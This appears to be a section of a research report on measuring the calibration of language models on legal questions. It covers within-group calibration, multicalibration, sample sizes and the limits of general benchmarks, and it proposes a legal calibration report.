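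## How a good average can hide a badly calibrated group

A model could get a perfect calibration score on a standard test even if its stated confidence stayed at 90% on obscure law while its accuracy there fell sharply. The score covers all the questions together, so overconfidence on some can cancel underconfidence on others.

Within-group calibration is measured on one kind of question at a time. A model is calibrated within a group if its confidence matches its accuracy on those questions at every level of confidence. Average calibration requires this match only across the whole test.

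### A thousand questions at 90% confidence

Suppose that a model answers 1,000 questions about cases and states 90% confidence every time, with these invented results:

| | Questions | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known cases | 900 | 864 | 96% | −6 points |
| Obscure cases | 100 | 36 | 36% | +54 points |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 0 |

At 90% confidence, the model should get 810 of the answers on well-known cases right, but it gets 864, which is 54 more. On obscure cases it should get 90 right but gets 36, which is 54 fewer. Because every answer has the same confidence, the ECE formula puts them all in one group, where the two differences cancel and average confidence and accuracy are both 90%. The ECE is therefore zero, although obscure cases account for 64 of the 100 wrong answers.

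The zero also depends on the mix of questions. Here is the same model, with the same accuracy on each kind of case, on four different tests:

| Share of obscure questions | Overall accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 0.06 |
| 10% | 90% | 0 |
| 50% | 66% | 0.24 |
| 100% | 36% | 0.54 |

If *q* is the share of obscure questions, the ECE is | 0.60*q* − 0.06 |. The ECE therefore depends on the test's mix of questions as well as on the model. A tenant whose questions all concern obscure law faces the error in the last row, whatever ECE the developer published.

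### What happens when confidence falls

The flat 90% confidence is an assumption. In the 2024 study by Dahl and colleagues, confidence measured by sampling agreement mostly fell for lower courts. The next table keeps the same 900 and 100 questions and the same answers, but lowers the model's confidence on the obscure cases. It also gives the Brier score, a measure of squared error where lower is better.

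| Confidence on obscure cases | Gap on obscure cases | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 54 points | 0 | 0.090 |
| 80% | 44 points | 0.098 | 0.080 |
| 60% | 24 points | 0.078 | 0.067 |
| 36% | 0 | 0.054 | 0.061 |

When the two kinds of case have different confidence levels, ECE measures their calibration gaps separately. In the second row it is 0.9 × 0.06 + 0.1 × 0.44 = 0.098. ECE has risen from zero even though the model is better calibrated on obscure cases and no worse on the others. A buyer who chose by lowest ECE would pick the model in the first row, which has the same confidence in both kinds of case and so gives no warning about the obscure ones. The Brier score ranks the four models correctly.

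Accuracy is 90% in every row, so it doesn't show the change either. Another common measure is ranking, the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it by how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. In the first row every pair is a tie, so the score is 0.5, the same as chance. The score doesn't distinguish the other three rows, because it is 0.80 whether the gap on obscure cases is 44 points or zero.

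A lawyer deciding which citations to check first only needs the model's confidence scores to rank them well, but someone deciding whether an answer is safe to rely on needs the scores to match how often the model is right.

*Beyond calibration* (2022) estimates the harm from hidden groups, which statisticians call grouping loss. In the first row of the table it is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and the 90% that both groups share:

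0.9 × 0.06² + 0.1 × 0.54² = 0.032

That is more than a third of the model's Brier score of 0.090. Grouping loss also occurs in real systems. *Beyond calibration* found large differences in error between groups in image and language models that were calibrated on average, although some of the models were calibrated only after correction. Estimates of grouping loss can be much too low because they include only the differences between groups that researchers have found.

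### Why one rule for every answer fails

Developers usually correct poor calibration by rescaling. They collect questions with known answers, compare the model's confidence with its accuracy, and derive a rule that converts each confidence level into a new one. If answers given with 90% confidence are right 70% of the time, the rule changes 90% to 70%.

Such a rule uses only the old confidence. In the example, that is 90% for both kinds of case, so both must receive the same new value, *r*. The gap between accuracy and confidence is then 96% − *r* on well-known cases and *r* − 36% on obscure ones. The two gaps add up to 60 points, so at least one of them is 30 points or more. Setting *r* to 66% makes both gaps exactly 30 points, but it raises the overall ECE from zero to 0.24, so a developer who judged the rule by its ECE would keep the confidence at 90%.

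Rescaling can help if the two groups already differ in confidence. If the model's confidence were 99% on well-known cases and 95% on obscure ones, rescaling could change those figures to the correct 96% and 36%. It would work less well on real answers, because the two groups' confidence levels overlap.

In an appendix, Dahl and colleagues rescaled the confidence scores using Platt scaling, which passes each score through an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers. The pooled ECE fell from 0.190 to 0.033 for GPT-4 and from 0.421 to 0.035 for Llama 2, with smaller improvements for GPT-3.5 (to 0.051) and PaLM 2 (to 0.049).

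Llama 2's improvement is the largest but the least useful, because the curve compressed all of its confidence scores below 0.3. Llama 2 hallucinated on about 88% of these questions, so giving every answer 12% confidence would bring the ECE near zero without helping a user tell right answers from wrong ones. The low scores also make the model underconfident on questions it usually gets right. With examples in the prompt, Llama 2 named the court correctly for 99.5% of Supreme Court cases, so a confidence below 30% is at least 69 points too low for those answers.

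The appendix also gives a rescaled ECE for each task and court level, and most of these are close to zero. Dahl and colleagues seem to have fitted a separate curve each time, because Llama 2's ECE on naming the Supreme Court is 0.000, which would be impossible if its confidence were below 0.3. Separate curves can correct each group's calibration if someone knows which group a question belongs to and has enough checked answers from that group. They do not mention testing the curves on new questions, so the results may look better than they would in practice.

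Two of these results show how the method can fail. GPT-3.5's ECE on Supreme Court citations rose from 0.029 to 0.100 with examples in the prompt. Llama 2's ECE on the existence of district-court cases stayed at 0.996, probably because it had answered that none of the cases existed, and the fitting procedure needs both right and wrong answers.

A rule derived from one set of questions can also worsen the Brier score on another. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The model answered 83% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, but only 21% on PopQA, a set of short factual questions. Applying a single rule derived from MMLU to PopQA worsened the Brier score from 0.382 to 0.464, while a rule derived from PopQA itself lowered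 it to 0.148.

A single rescaling rule can leave hidden groups worse calibrated, even on the kind of questions it was fitted to. In one experiment in *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024), ordinary rescaling improved the Brier score but raised grouping loss from 0.95 to 1.14 on the study's scale. A correction that accounted for subgroups reduced grouping loss.

### Multicalibration

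Multicalibration extends within-group calibration to many groups at once. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues developed it in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) to prevent unfair predictions about people. In their example, a bank predicts who will repay a loan. If the bank gives every member of a disadvantaged community that community's average chance of repayment, its predictions are perfectly calibrated for the community, but it penalises the members who would certainly repay.

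The remedy is to specify a collection of groups, which may overlap, and require calibration in all of them. For every group *S* in the collection and every confidence level *v*,

| accuracy of the answers in *S* with confidence *v* − *v* | ≤ α

where α is the largest gap allowed. The formal version makes an exception for a small share of each group, because some confidence levels will contain too few answers to measure. An 1890 land dispute from a Nebraska court could count towards the groups for its court level, state and age, and the model's confidence would have to be right on average in each.

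The method starts with the model's existing confidence scores and corrects them one step at a time. In a common version, each step finds the combination of group and confidence level with the largest squared gap, weighted by its share of the questions, and replaces the confidence there with the measured accuracy. In the example, the first step lowers confidence on the obscure cases to 36%, since their weighted squared gap is larger (0.1 × 0.54² = 0.029, compared with 0.9 × 0.06² = 0.003). The second step raises confidence on the well-known cases to 96%, and the process stops. Each step lowers the Brier score by the weighted squared gap it removes, from 0.090 to 0.061 and then to 0.058. The method doesn't change the language model or its answers.

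Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that this can work for any collection of sufficiently large groups, and that it costs little or nothing in overall accuracy. The guarantee extends to new questions as long as they come from the same source as the checked ones. The number of checked answers it requires grows in proportion to

log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5)

where γ is the smallest group's share of all questions. Adding groups is cheap: going from 50 to 5,000 roughly doubles the requirement. Precision and small groups are expensive. Halving the permitted gap multiplies the requirement by about 45, and allowing groups that make up 1% of questions instead of 10% multiplies it by about 32. These are worst-case figures, and the formula leaves out a constant, so it shows how the cost grows but not how many answers a particular project needs.

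The calibration guarantee can't cover every conceivable group, because each question could then be its own group, and the model's confidence would have to be right for each one separately. The groups must also be identifiable before anyone knows the answer. A case citation gives the court level and year, but a tenant's question about a deposit may not even mention the state.

### Multicalibration of language models

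*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) applied the idea to language models by sorting prompts into groups and correcting confidence within each. Fedorova and colleagues extended this approach on four general benchmarks. They asked Qwen3-8B whether its own answer was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "True" as the starting confidence. A program then sorted the questions into 27 to 42 overlapping topics per benchmark.

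Correcting by topic made the biggest difference on PopQA. With one rule for all questions, the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy in the worst topic was 0.436, or a typical gap of about 66 points. Correcting by topic reduced it to 0.090, or about 30 points. On MMLU, the worst topic improved from 0.061 to 0.031, a change small enough to be chance. A corrected model could therefore still be badly overconfident in its worst topic, and choosing the right groups seems to matter most where accuracy is low.

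Correcting confidence by topic can still leave badly calibrated groups within a topic. Among computer-security questions in MMLU with corrected confidence between 70% and 80%, average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% where the model's written reasoning had treated more than one answer as plausible, compared with 90.6% for the rest, even though average confidence was about 76% in both groups. Judging from these percentages, the groups contained only about 34 and 53 answers, and the researchers chose this case as an illustration, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

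Adding groups based on the model's reasoning lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15% compared with topics alone. These groups also transferred better. Correcting confidence on PopQA using only reasoning groups from MMLU lowered the Brier score from 0.382 to 0.245, whereas the single rule had made it worse. Signs of doubt in a model's reasoning might also help with obscure law, where few checked answers exist. No known study has tested this or multicalibrated a model by court level or jurisdiction.

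The method is practical at scale when data is plentiful. According to *MCGrad* (2025), Meta uses a version of it on hundreds of machine-learning models, and it beat Platt scaling on 24 of the 27 models in one set of live tests. That version needs only a list of relevant features, such as age or country, and finds the badly calibrated groups itself. But the data is harder to get in law, because a lawyer usually has to read the case to check whether a model has described its holding correctly, whereas a company can record automatically whether a user clicked on something.

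Language is a close parallel to jurisdiction. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) compared eight model families in more than 100 languages and found that models such as Llama 3 were well calibrated only in English. Aya, a family designed for many languages, was overconfident in all of them, including English. Testing only in English would therefore have revealed Aya's overconfidence but not Llama 3's poor calibration in other languages.

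### How many checked answers does one group need?

Before correcting a group, a researcher has to measure it. Suppose the true gap between confidence and accuracy is 10 points. The number of checked answers needed for an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no gap, is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *p*(1 − *p*) / 0.10²

where *p* is the accuracy in that group. The answer is about 196 if accuracy is 50%, the hardest case, and about 125 if it is 20% or 80%. Each answer must concern a different question, since asking the same one ten times adds little information about the group.

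| Aim, at 50% accuracy | Per group | 94 district courts | 50 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap to within 10 points | 96 | about 9,000 | 4,800 |
| Detect a 10-point gap | 196 | about 18,400 | 9,800 |
| Estimate the gap to within 5 points | 384 | about 36,100 | 19,200 |

These figures are for the average gap in each group. Calculating an ECE for each group would take several times as many answers, because the researcher would have to measure accuracy at each confidence level. Searching for the worst court would also take more answers. If the researcher tested each of 94 districts with a 5% risk of a false alarm, about five would appear miscalibrated even if none were. Keeping the risk of even one false alarm at 5% would take about 460 answers per district, or more than 43,000 in total.

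Dahl and colleagues sampled 5,000 district-court cases, enough to measure the district courts as a whole very precisely. But that is an average of only about 53 cases for each of the 94 districts, with a margin of error of up to 13 points. Because they sampled by state, New York's four districts may have had only about 25 cases each, with a margin of up to 20 points.

A program can check answers to questions such as who wrote an opinion, and 18,400 of them is a modest number next to that study's 800,000 queries. Having lawyers check that many answers would be a huge undertaking. Even a survey of 50 states at 196 answers each would require them to check nearly eleven times as many answers as they did for *Place Matters*.

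Random sampling makes small groups even harder to measure. If a state accounts for 1% of the questions in a general legal test, the test needs about 19,600 questions to include 196 from that state. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the same number of questions from each state, as long as they reweight the results before reporting an overall average.

Gaps as large as the one in the worked example can be found by checking far fewer answers. Suppose a researcher checks 20 answers from each district, or 1,880 in all, and flags any district where 12 or fewer are right. If the model's 90% confidence is justified, a district will be flagged only about once in 2,400 tries. If the model's real accuracy in a district is 36%, the test will flag that district 99% of the time. A small survey like this could show whether a model is severely overconfident in any district, and researchers could then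 have their lawyers focus on the districts it flags.

Combining groups also saves effort. Grouping cases by the 13 courts of appeals would require about 2,500 answers, and grouping them into three bands by how often later courts cite them would require about 600. But each combined group's result is again an average, so a circuit can look well calibrated even when one of its districts is badly calibrated.

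## What calibration on a general benchmark shows about legal questions

Developers publish calibration and hallucination figures from general benchmarks. These figures differ in the kind of confidence they measure, the questions they cover and the way they treat abstention, and several don't measure calibration in the strict sense. A good figure doesn't by itself show that a model's confidence is reliable on legal questions, though readers can easily take it that way.

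### What developers and testers have reported since 2022

The optimistic view goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic. They found that large models were well calibrated on many kinds of multiple-choice question when the options were suitably formatted. They also trained models to predict whether they would know an answer. Those predictions partly carried over to new kinds of task but were less well calibrated there.

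OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) measured the model's calibration on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. GPT-4's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 before post-training, which is close to perfect, and 0.074 afterward. The public used post-trained models.

Later tests use short-answer factual questions instead of multiple choice. OpenAI's SimpleQA (2024) has 4,326 questions, and two people had to agree independently on each answer. According to an online summary, *SimpleQA*, every model overstated its confidence, although the stated figures gave some indication of accuracy. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) has 2,500 expert-level questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. Leading models of the time were asked to state their confidence on it, and their calibration errors exceeded 70 percentage points.

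*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is the most relevant general test here because law is one of its six fields. It comes from researchers at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Anthropic ran its Claude Mythos Preview model on this test and on 100Q-Hard, an internal set of difficult factual questions, and *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarizes the results.

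| Test | Confidence measured | Questions | Treatment of abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 technical report | Probability of each option | Multiple choice, many subjects | Not an option |
| SimpleQA | Stated percentage, sampling agreement, willingness to answer | Short facts on general topics | Counted separately |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Stated percentage | Expert-level, many subjects | Counted as wrong |
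| AA-Omniscience | Willingness to answer | 6,000 expert-level facts on 42 topics, some in law | No points gained or lost |
| 100Q-Hard | Willingness to answer | Difficult facts | No points gained or lost |

Most of these general benchmarks contain little law. *SimpleQA Failure Analysis*, another outside summary, lists SimpleQA's ten topics, which include sports, television and video games but not law. MMLU has law questions, but many are in the style of the bar exam, which tests general rules rather than the law of one state.

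Some system cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, report error rates on ordinary use instead. The news site Aigazine describes one such test in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2. On thousands of prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations, 5.8% of the model's responses contained a major error, compared with 8.8% for GPT-5.1. The test measures accuracy, not confidence, and errors on local law could hardly affect the result. If 1% of the prompts concerned local law and the error rate on them doubled from 25% to 50%, the overall rate would rise by 0.25 percentage points.

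### A low hallucination rate is not calibration

AA-Omniscience shows how easily readers can misunderstand a hallucination rate. The models answer closed-book, and the prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The main score is

score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

Partly right answers and abstentions score zero on the AA-Omniscience test. When the test appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. Artificial Analysis' October 2026 results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54.

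The test's hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model did not answer correctly:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + abstained)

It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. A user who has just received an answer needs to know something different, which is how likely that answer is to be wrong. The published figures are enough to estimate this. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, was right on 68% of questions and scored 46, so it must have been wrong on 68 − 46 = 22%. The same arithmetic gives these approximate results:

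| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | 58% |
| GPT-5, high setting (2025) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | 56% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (2026) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7% |

Haiku's hallucination rate was less than a third of GPT-5's, and Jackson and colleagues placed it among the more reliable models. Its rate was lower because it answered less often. When either model gave a definite answer, that answer was wrong more than half the time, and Haiku's answers were no safer to rely on than GPT-5's.

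Gemini 4 Carbon did well on both measures. The 2025 and 2026 rows cover different sets of questions, so they measure progress only roughly, but the improvement is large. Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Carbon but guessed far more often. Mythos Preview had similar results to Fable on 100Q-Hard. It answered 60.1% of the questions correctly, expressed uncertainty on 12.9%, and got the remaining 27% wrong. It therefore expressed uncertainty on about a third of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

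A very low hallucination rate may even be a sign that a model knows little. The test's earlier results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, listed the lowest rate (1%) for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that probably declined to answer almost every question.

Whether a model answers also shows only whether its confidence was high enough for it to answer, not whether the answers it held with 80% confidence were right 80% of the time. The score adds one point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer, so a model scores best by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could halve the penalty, which would lower that threshold to one in three, but a lawyer would want a much higher threshold than either.

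The published results don't show how the models' reliability in law compares with their reliability in other fields. Artificial Analysis shows each model's score in a field as a colour, on a scale from the worst model in that field to the best. Readers can therefore see that Claude 4.1 Opus led in law in 2025, but not whether law was harder than medicine or business. Outsiders can't work this out reliably from the public questions either, because those make up only a tenth of the set, which Jackson and colleagues consider too few for results by field.

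### The transfer argument and its two conclusions

The argument against relying on general benchmarks in law has four premises:

1. People with legal questions ask about obscure law more often than the benchmark does.
2. Models are less accurate on obscure law.
3. Their confidence does not fall enough to match.
4. The benchmark figure is an average over the benchmark's own questions.

It concludes that the figure does not establish that a model is calibrated for people with legal questions. This means only that nobody has shown the calibration to carry over. People often draw the stronger conclusion that models are worse calibrated in law than on the benchmark.

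The weak conclusion requires only premise 4 and some difference between legal users' questions and the benchmark's that could affect calibration. Premise 4 is true by definition, and AA-Omniscience provides an example. When Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from the benchmark, most models' scores fell, and the company told readers that this was due to the change in questions, not a decline in the models.

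The strong conclusion needs numbers. If overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy, then moving from the benchmark to legal questions changes it by

change in overconfidence = fall in accuracy − fall in confidence

Both falls have to come from the same model and the same measure of confidence. The result also depends on the benchmark, as these invented figures show:

| | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
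|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice benchmark | 90% | 92% | 2 points |
| Users' legal questions | 60% | 85% | 25 points |
| Benchmark of rare facts | 20% | 80% | 60 points |

The model is 23 points more overconfident on legal questions than on the multiple-choice benchmark, but 35 points less overconfident than on the benchmark of rare facts. Whether it is worse calibrated in law therefore depends on which benchmark is used for comparison.

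### What do people with legal questions ask?

No known study has counted the legal questions that people put to chatbots by jurisdiction, court level or age of the law. The evidence for premise 1 comes from the courts. Lou and Shin cite a New York report that 98% of tenants in the state's eviction cases had no lawyer in 2013. They also say that people without lawyers are mostly poorer and have problems ranging from eviction to unpaid wages.

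State and local law governs most such disputes, so a tenant's question about an eviction is likely to concern the law of one state, and sometimes one city. This is good indirect support for premise 1 on jurisdiction, at least compared with benchmarks such as SimpleQA and MMLU.

The support is weaker for court level and prominence. The statute a tenant needs may be among the most discussed provisions in that state's law, and few tenants will ask who wrote a trial-court opinion. Lawyers drafting briefs do look for particular cases, so their questions may be closer to those that Dahl and colleagues tested. Court statistics are also a poor substitute for a record of the questions people ask. Many people with legal problems never go to court, and students and curious readers ask about famous cases such as *Marbury v. Madison* too.

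Premise 1 may be false for AA-Omniscience, which is meant to contain questions that only an expert could answer. One example in its grading instructions is the question of which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case. Hardly any self-represented litigants will ask about anything so obscure.

A company that runs a chatbot could settle much of this by sampling legal conversations, removing personal details, and recording which jurisdiction each question concerned and what kind of authority would answer it. Researchers could then label the benchmark's questions the same way and compare the proportions.

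A test about law can also have the wrong mix of questions. *The Factuality of Large Language Models in the Legal Domain* (2024) presents 8,920 questions built from items in Wikidata, a public database of facts, that are linked to encyclopedia articles about law. Models were allowed to abstain, and the paper argues that earlier studies increased hallucinations by forcing models to answer. But the questions favor subjects prominent enough to have an encyclopedia article, and 730 of them ask only for the language of a work or name. A model could therefore be well calibrated on this test but badly calibrated on questions about, for example, eviction rules in Ohio.

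### Questions that no lawyer has prepared

Legal users' questions also differ from benchmark questions in their wording. Lou and Shin argue that existing legal benchmarks test models on facts that a lawyer has already selected and ordered, which a person without a lawyer can't be expected to do. They cite a survey in which federal judges and court clerks complained that self-represented litigants left out important facts or buried them in long narratives. In an experiment with a mock online court, lay people and lawyers wrote claims from the same facts. Retired judges, who did not know who had written each claim, generally rated the lay versions lower, with exceptions in both directions.

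Lou and Shin then altered multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a benchmark of law-school exams, to resemble the way lay people write. All three models they tested became less accurate. The experiment was small, and it measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether confidence fell too.

Research outside law gives some reason to doubt that calibration on a general benchmark carries over to legal questions. In one study, models filled in missing facts with their own assumptions 41% of the time without telling the user. In another, training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average. A third found that leading models became more confident when researchers gave them more context, even though it still wasn't enough to answer the question. A tenant who tells a long story but leaves out one essential date would put a model in the same situation.

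None of these three studies tested self-represented litigants, so the link to legal questions is an inference. But even if every user asked about well-known rules, a benchmark of carefully prepared questions might give a poor idea of how a model's confidence behaves on the questions they write.

### Which premises hold, and for which models?

Premise 2 holds between the Supreme Court and the appeals courts for the four 2023 models that Dahl and colleagues tested, and between Los Angeles and the other two cities in *Place Matters* for three models from late 2024. It is uncertain for the strongest models of 2026, which made almost no errors on a selected set of multiple-choice questions about Chinese, Californian and German law.

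These studies compare one part of the law with another, but the strong conclusion depends on how legal questions compare with the benchmark. A model can be less accurate on obscure law than on famous law without being less accurate than it is on Humanity's Last Exam.

The evidence on premise 3 depends on how confidence is measured. In the 2023 models, agreement between sampled answers mostly fell on obscure law, but not enough to eliminate overconfidence. Willingness to answer fell only on some kinds of question. Chen and colleagues found newer models very willing to answer, but their results don't show whether that changes on obscure cases. No known study has tested premise 3 using stated percentages or assertive wording as the measure of confidence.

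Comparing GPT-4's results on general and legal questions comes closest to a direct test of the strong conclusion. OpenAI reported an ECE of 0.074 on part of MMLU, and Dahl and colleagues reported 0.190 on their legal tasks, about two and a half times as high. We would expect this increase if the strong conclusion were true. But OpenAI measured confidence by the probabilities GPT-4 gave to listed options, while Dahl and colleagues measured it by agreement among repeated answers to questions that mostly had no list. The legal questions were also much harder, and equally hard questions about sports might have produced the same increase.

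The weak conclusion is therefore well supported for every benchmark in the first table. The strong conclusion is plausible but unproven for tests like MMLU, and it may well be false for tests made up of very hard questions.

### Benchmarks that already show overconfidence

Newer benchmarks such as SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience consist largely of questions about rare facts, and many models look overconfident on them. If ordinary legal questions are easier, a tenant who asks one may get a better-calibrated answer than the published figures suggest.

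This is a good reply to the strong conclusion, but it doesn't affect the weak one. A pessimistic figure may be as wrong for a particular user as an optimistic one. Part of the overconfidence could also come from how researchers choose the questions. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with 70% confidence and gets 700 right. If the researchers keep only the 300 it got wrong, its accuracy on the finished benchmark is zero, and it appears 70 points overconfident.

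Real selection is less extreme but works in the same direction. Humanity's Last Exam discarded questions that leading models could answer, and Jackson and colleagues tried their questions on models from many companies to make sure the set was hard enough. The effect should be strongest for the models used in the selection and for others that make similar mistakes. Questions can also be hard for reasons other than obscurity. Half the questions in a newer, 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam are reasoning questions, according to Artificial Analysis. Overconfidence in mathematics is weak evidence of overconfidence about rare case law.

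The stronger version of the objection relies on the recent good results. Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4% on AA-Omniscience, which means that when it lacks the right answer, it gives a wrong one only 4% of the time. The test covers 42 topics and includes legal questions about particular cases and statutory provisions. A tendency this general would probably also hold for questions about eviction in Ohio.

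This is evidence that some current models may handle obscure law well, and it is stronger than anything available for the models of 2023. But when Jackson and colleagues compared 36 models, reliability varied by field. Grok 4 Fast, for example, came seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but 16th overall. The researchers conclude that anyone who needs specialised knowledge should test a model in that field. Many of their sources also come from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries, which they acknowledge could make the results a poor guide elsewhere.

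The benchmark's prompt also limits what its results show about legal questions. AA-Omniscience tells every model that it is better to admit ignorance than to be wrong, but people who ask about their landlord rarely add such an instruction. Chen and colleagues found that a similar instruction made some models abstain more, so a model that abstains on the benchmark may still guess when a user doesn't include one.

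### Sampling agreement and search

Another objection to premise 3 is that sampling agreement, or how often a model repeats an answer when asked the same question many times, falls on obscure questions, both in the 2023 legal tests and outside law. When OpenAI asked models each SimpleQA question 100 times, more frequent answers were more likely to be right, and for the best model, o1-preview, an answer's frequency came close to its accuracy. If developers showed this measure to users, the claim that models give no warning about obscure law would largely fail.

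That would be a good reason to publish sampling agreement for legal questions. It doesn't justify relying on the benchmark figures that developers publish now, because AA-Omniscience and 100Q-Hard measure willingness to answer, a different kind of confidence.

Another difficulty is that AA-Omniscience and 100Q-Hard test models without search, while many people now use systems that look things up. If search removes most errors about obscure law, premise 2 no longer holds for these systems, and the worry about closed-book calibration may seem out of date.

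But this objection also undermines the benchmark figure. A closed-book result is even weaker evidence about a product with search, whose errors come partly from missing documents and poor ranking of results. The calibration of the whole product has to be measured separately. The finding that models grow more confident with insufficient context is a particular concern here, because a search can return documents that are related but inadequate.

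Closed-book calibration still matters for a system that decides when to search. Jackson and colleagues point out that a badly calibrated model may use its tools unnecessarily and fail to use them when it should. A model with high confidence in its answer about the notice period for an eviction in Ohio may never look it up. Developers could test this by recording how often a model searches for each kind of legal question and how often its answers are wrong when it doesn't search.

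### What developers actually promise

Developers can reply that they never claimed calibration in law. A figure for MMLU or SimpleQA describes performance only on that benchmark, and readers who apply it to tenancy disputes are responsible for that mistake.

The documents partly support this. Jackson and colleagues write that their groupings of models by knowledge and reliability may not hold for other situations or for questions of a different difficulty. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its safety tests for users under 18 concentrate on difficult cases, so the results don't estimate how often problems occur in typical use. Those tests aren't about law, but the warning rests on the same principle as premise 4, that a rate from one mix of cases doesn't transfer to another.

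If the claims are this narrow, developers and critics agree on the weak conclusion. But the same sources also encourage wider use. Jackson and colleagues describe their score as extremely relevant to people choosing a model for a task in a particular field, and the test's name and law section reinforce that reading. A law firm has some reason to pick the model with the highest score, because that model probably answers more questions correctly and guesses less than the others. But the firm has no basis for assuming that the model's confidence is well calibrated in the jurisdictions where the firm works.

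OpenAI's card also describes how OpenAI tested whether Astra's resistance to malicious prompts would generalise, using prompts from an attacking system that had played no part in the model's training. Developers could test calibration in a similar way by leaving some jurisdictions out when they correct a model's confidence, then checking whether the correction also works there.

### What a legal calibration report would need

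A developer who wanted to claim calibration in law would have to publish more than one number. A useful report would contain at least the following:

| What to report | What a reader could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and confidence by court level, case age, prominence and jurisdiction, with the number of questions in each group | Whether the average hides a badly calibrated group |
| Stated confidence, sampling agreement and willingness to answer, each on its own | Whether the signal that users see is the one that works |
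| Counts of right, partly right, wrong and declined answers | Error rates under any scoring rule |
| The full prompt, with any instruction to abstain | Whether the result applies to ordinary use |
| Results from memory, with web search and with a named legal database, with dates | Whether the result applies to the reader's own system |
| The same questions in a lawyer's words and in a lay person's | Whether the result applies to people without lawyers |
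| How the researchers checked answers, and which sources they lacked | Whether a weak group reflects the model or the answer key |

Taranukhin and Shwartz propose that each question in a legal test come with a record of its legal context, including the kind of user and the date for which the answer should be correct. Researchers would check answers against a copy of the legal sources frozen on that date, so that a later change in the law doesn't turn a right answer into a wrong one. They could then change only the jurisdiction or the date and see whether the model's answer changes. A calibration test could also record whether the model's confidence changes.

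They also want scores to reflect possible harm. If a model states an unsupported deadline as settled law in a high-risk case, it would get no credit for how it handled the question, however sensible the rest of the reply. ECE treats overconfidence about the year of an opinion the same as overconfidence about the last day for an appeal, so a report should show results for deadlines and other high-risk points separately.

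The last row of the table matters because an incomplete answer key can create false differences between groups. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) checked models' legal citations against a database of known ones. With a sparse database, models seemed perfect on constitutional law and weakest on family and labour law. With a dense database, that pattern disappeared, and all 35 combinations of system and legal field scored at least 0.96, with 31 scoring 1.00.

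The sparse database held few citations to the family and labour codes, so the program marked real citations as unsupported. Constitutional law looked perfect because the program accepted every constitutional citation without checking it. Similar gaps in an answer key could make a model look badly calibrated on questions about a small state. If the key wrongly rejects a tenth of a model's correct answers about Wyoming, measured accuracy falls while confidence stays the same, and the model appears more overconfident there than it is.

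Jackson and colleagues used GPT-5 to write and filter their questions, and they acknowledge that this could favour related models. The answers are graded by an AI judge, which they chose because it agreed with human graders more closely than the alternatives did. A legal report would need to show that agreement for legal answers, preferably for each group, since a judge with little information about Wyoming law may miss errors about it.

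A basic version of such a report would be affordable. Three court levels and three periods make nine groups, and about 196 questions per group are enough to detect a ten-point gap between confidence and accuracy in most cases. That is roughly 1,800 questions, less than a third as many as in AA-Omniscience. If a program can check the answers, repeating every question ten times to measure sampling agreement adds computing costs but little human work. Questions that need a lawyer's review would cost far more. A developer could start with a few states where many tenants and workers have no lawyer, and say that its claim covers only those states.
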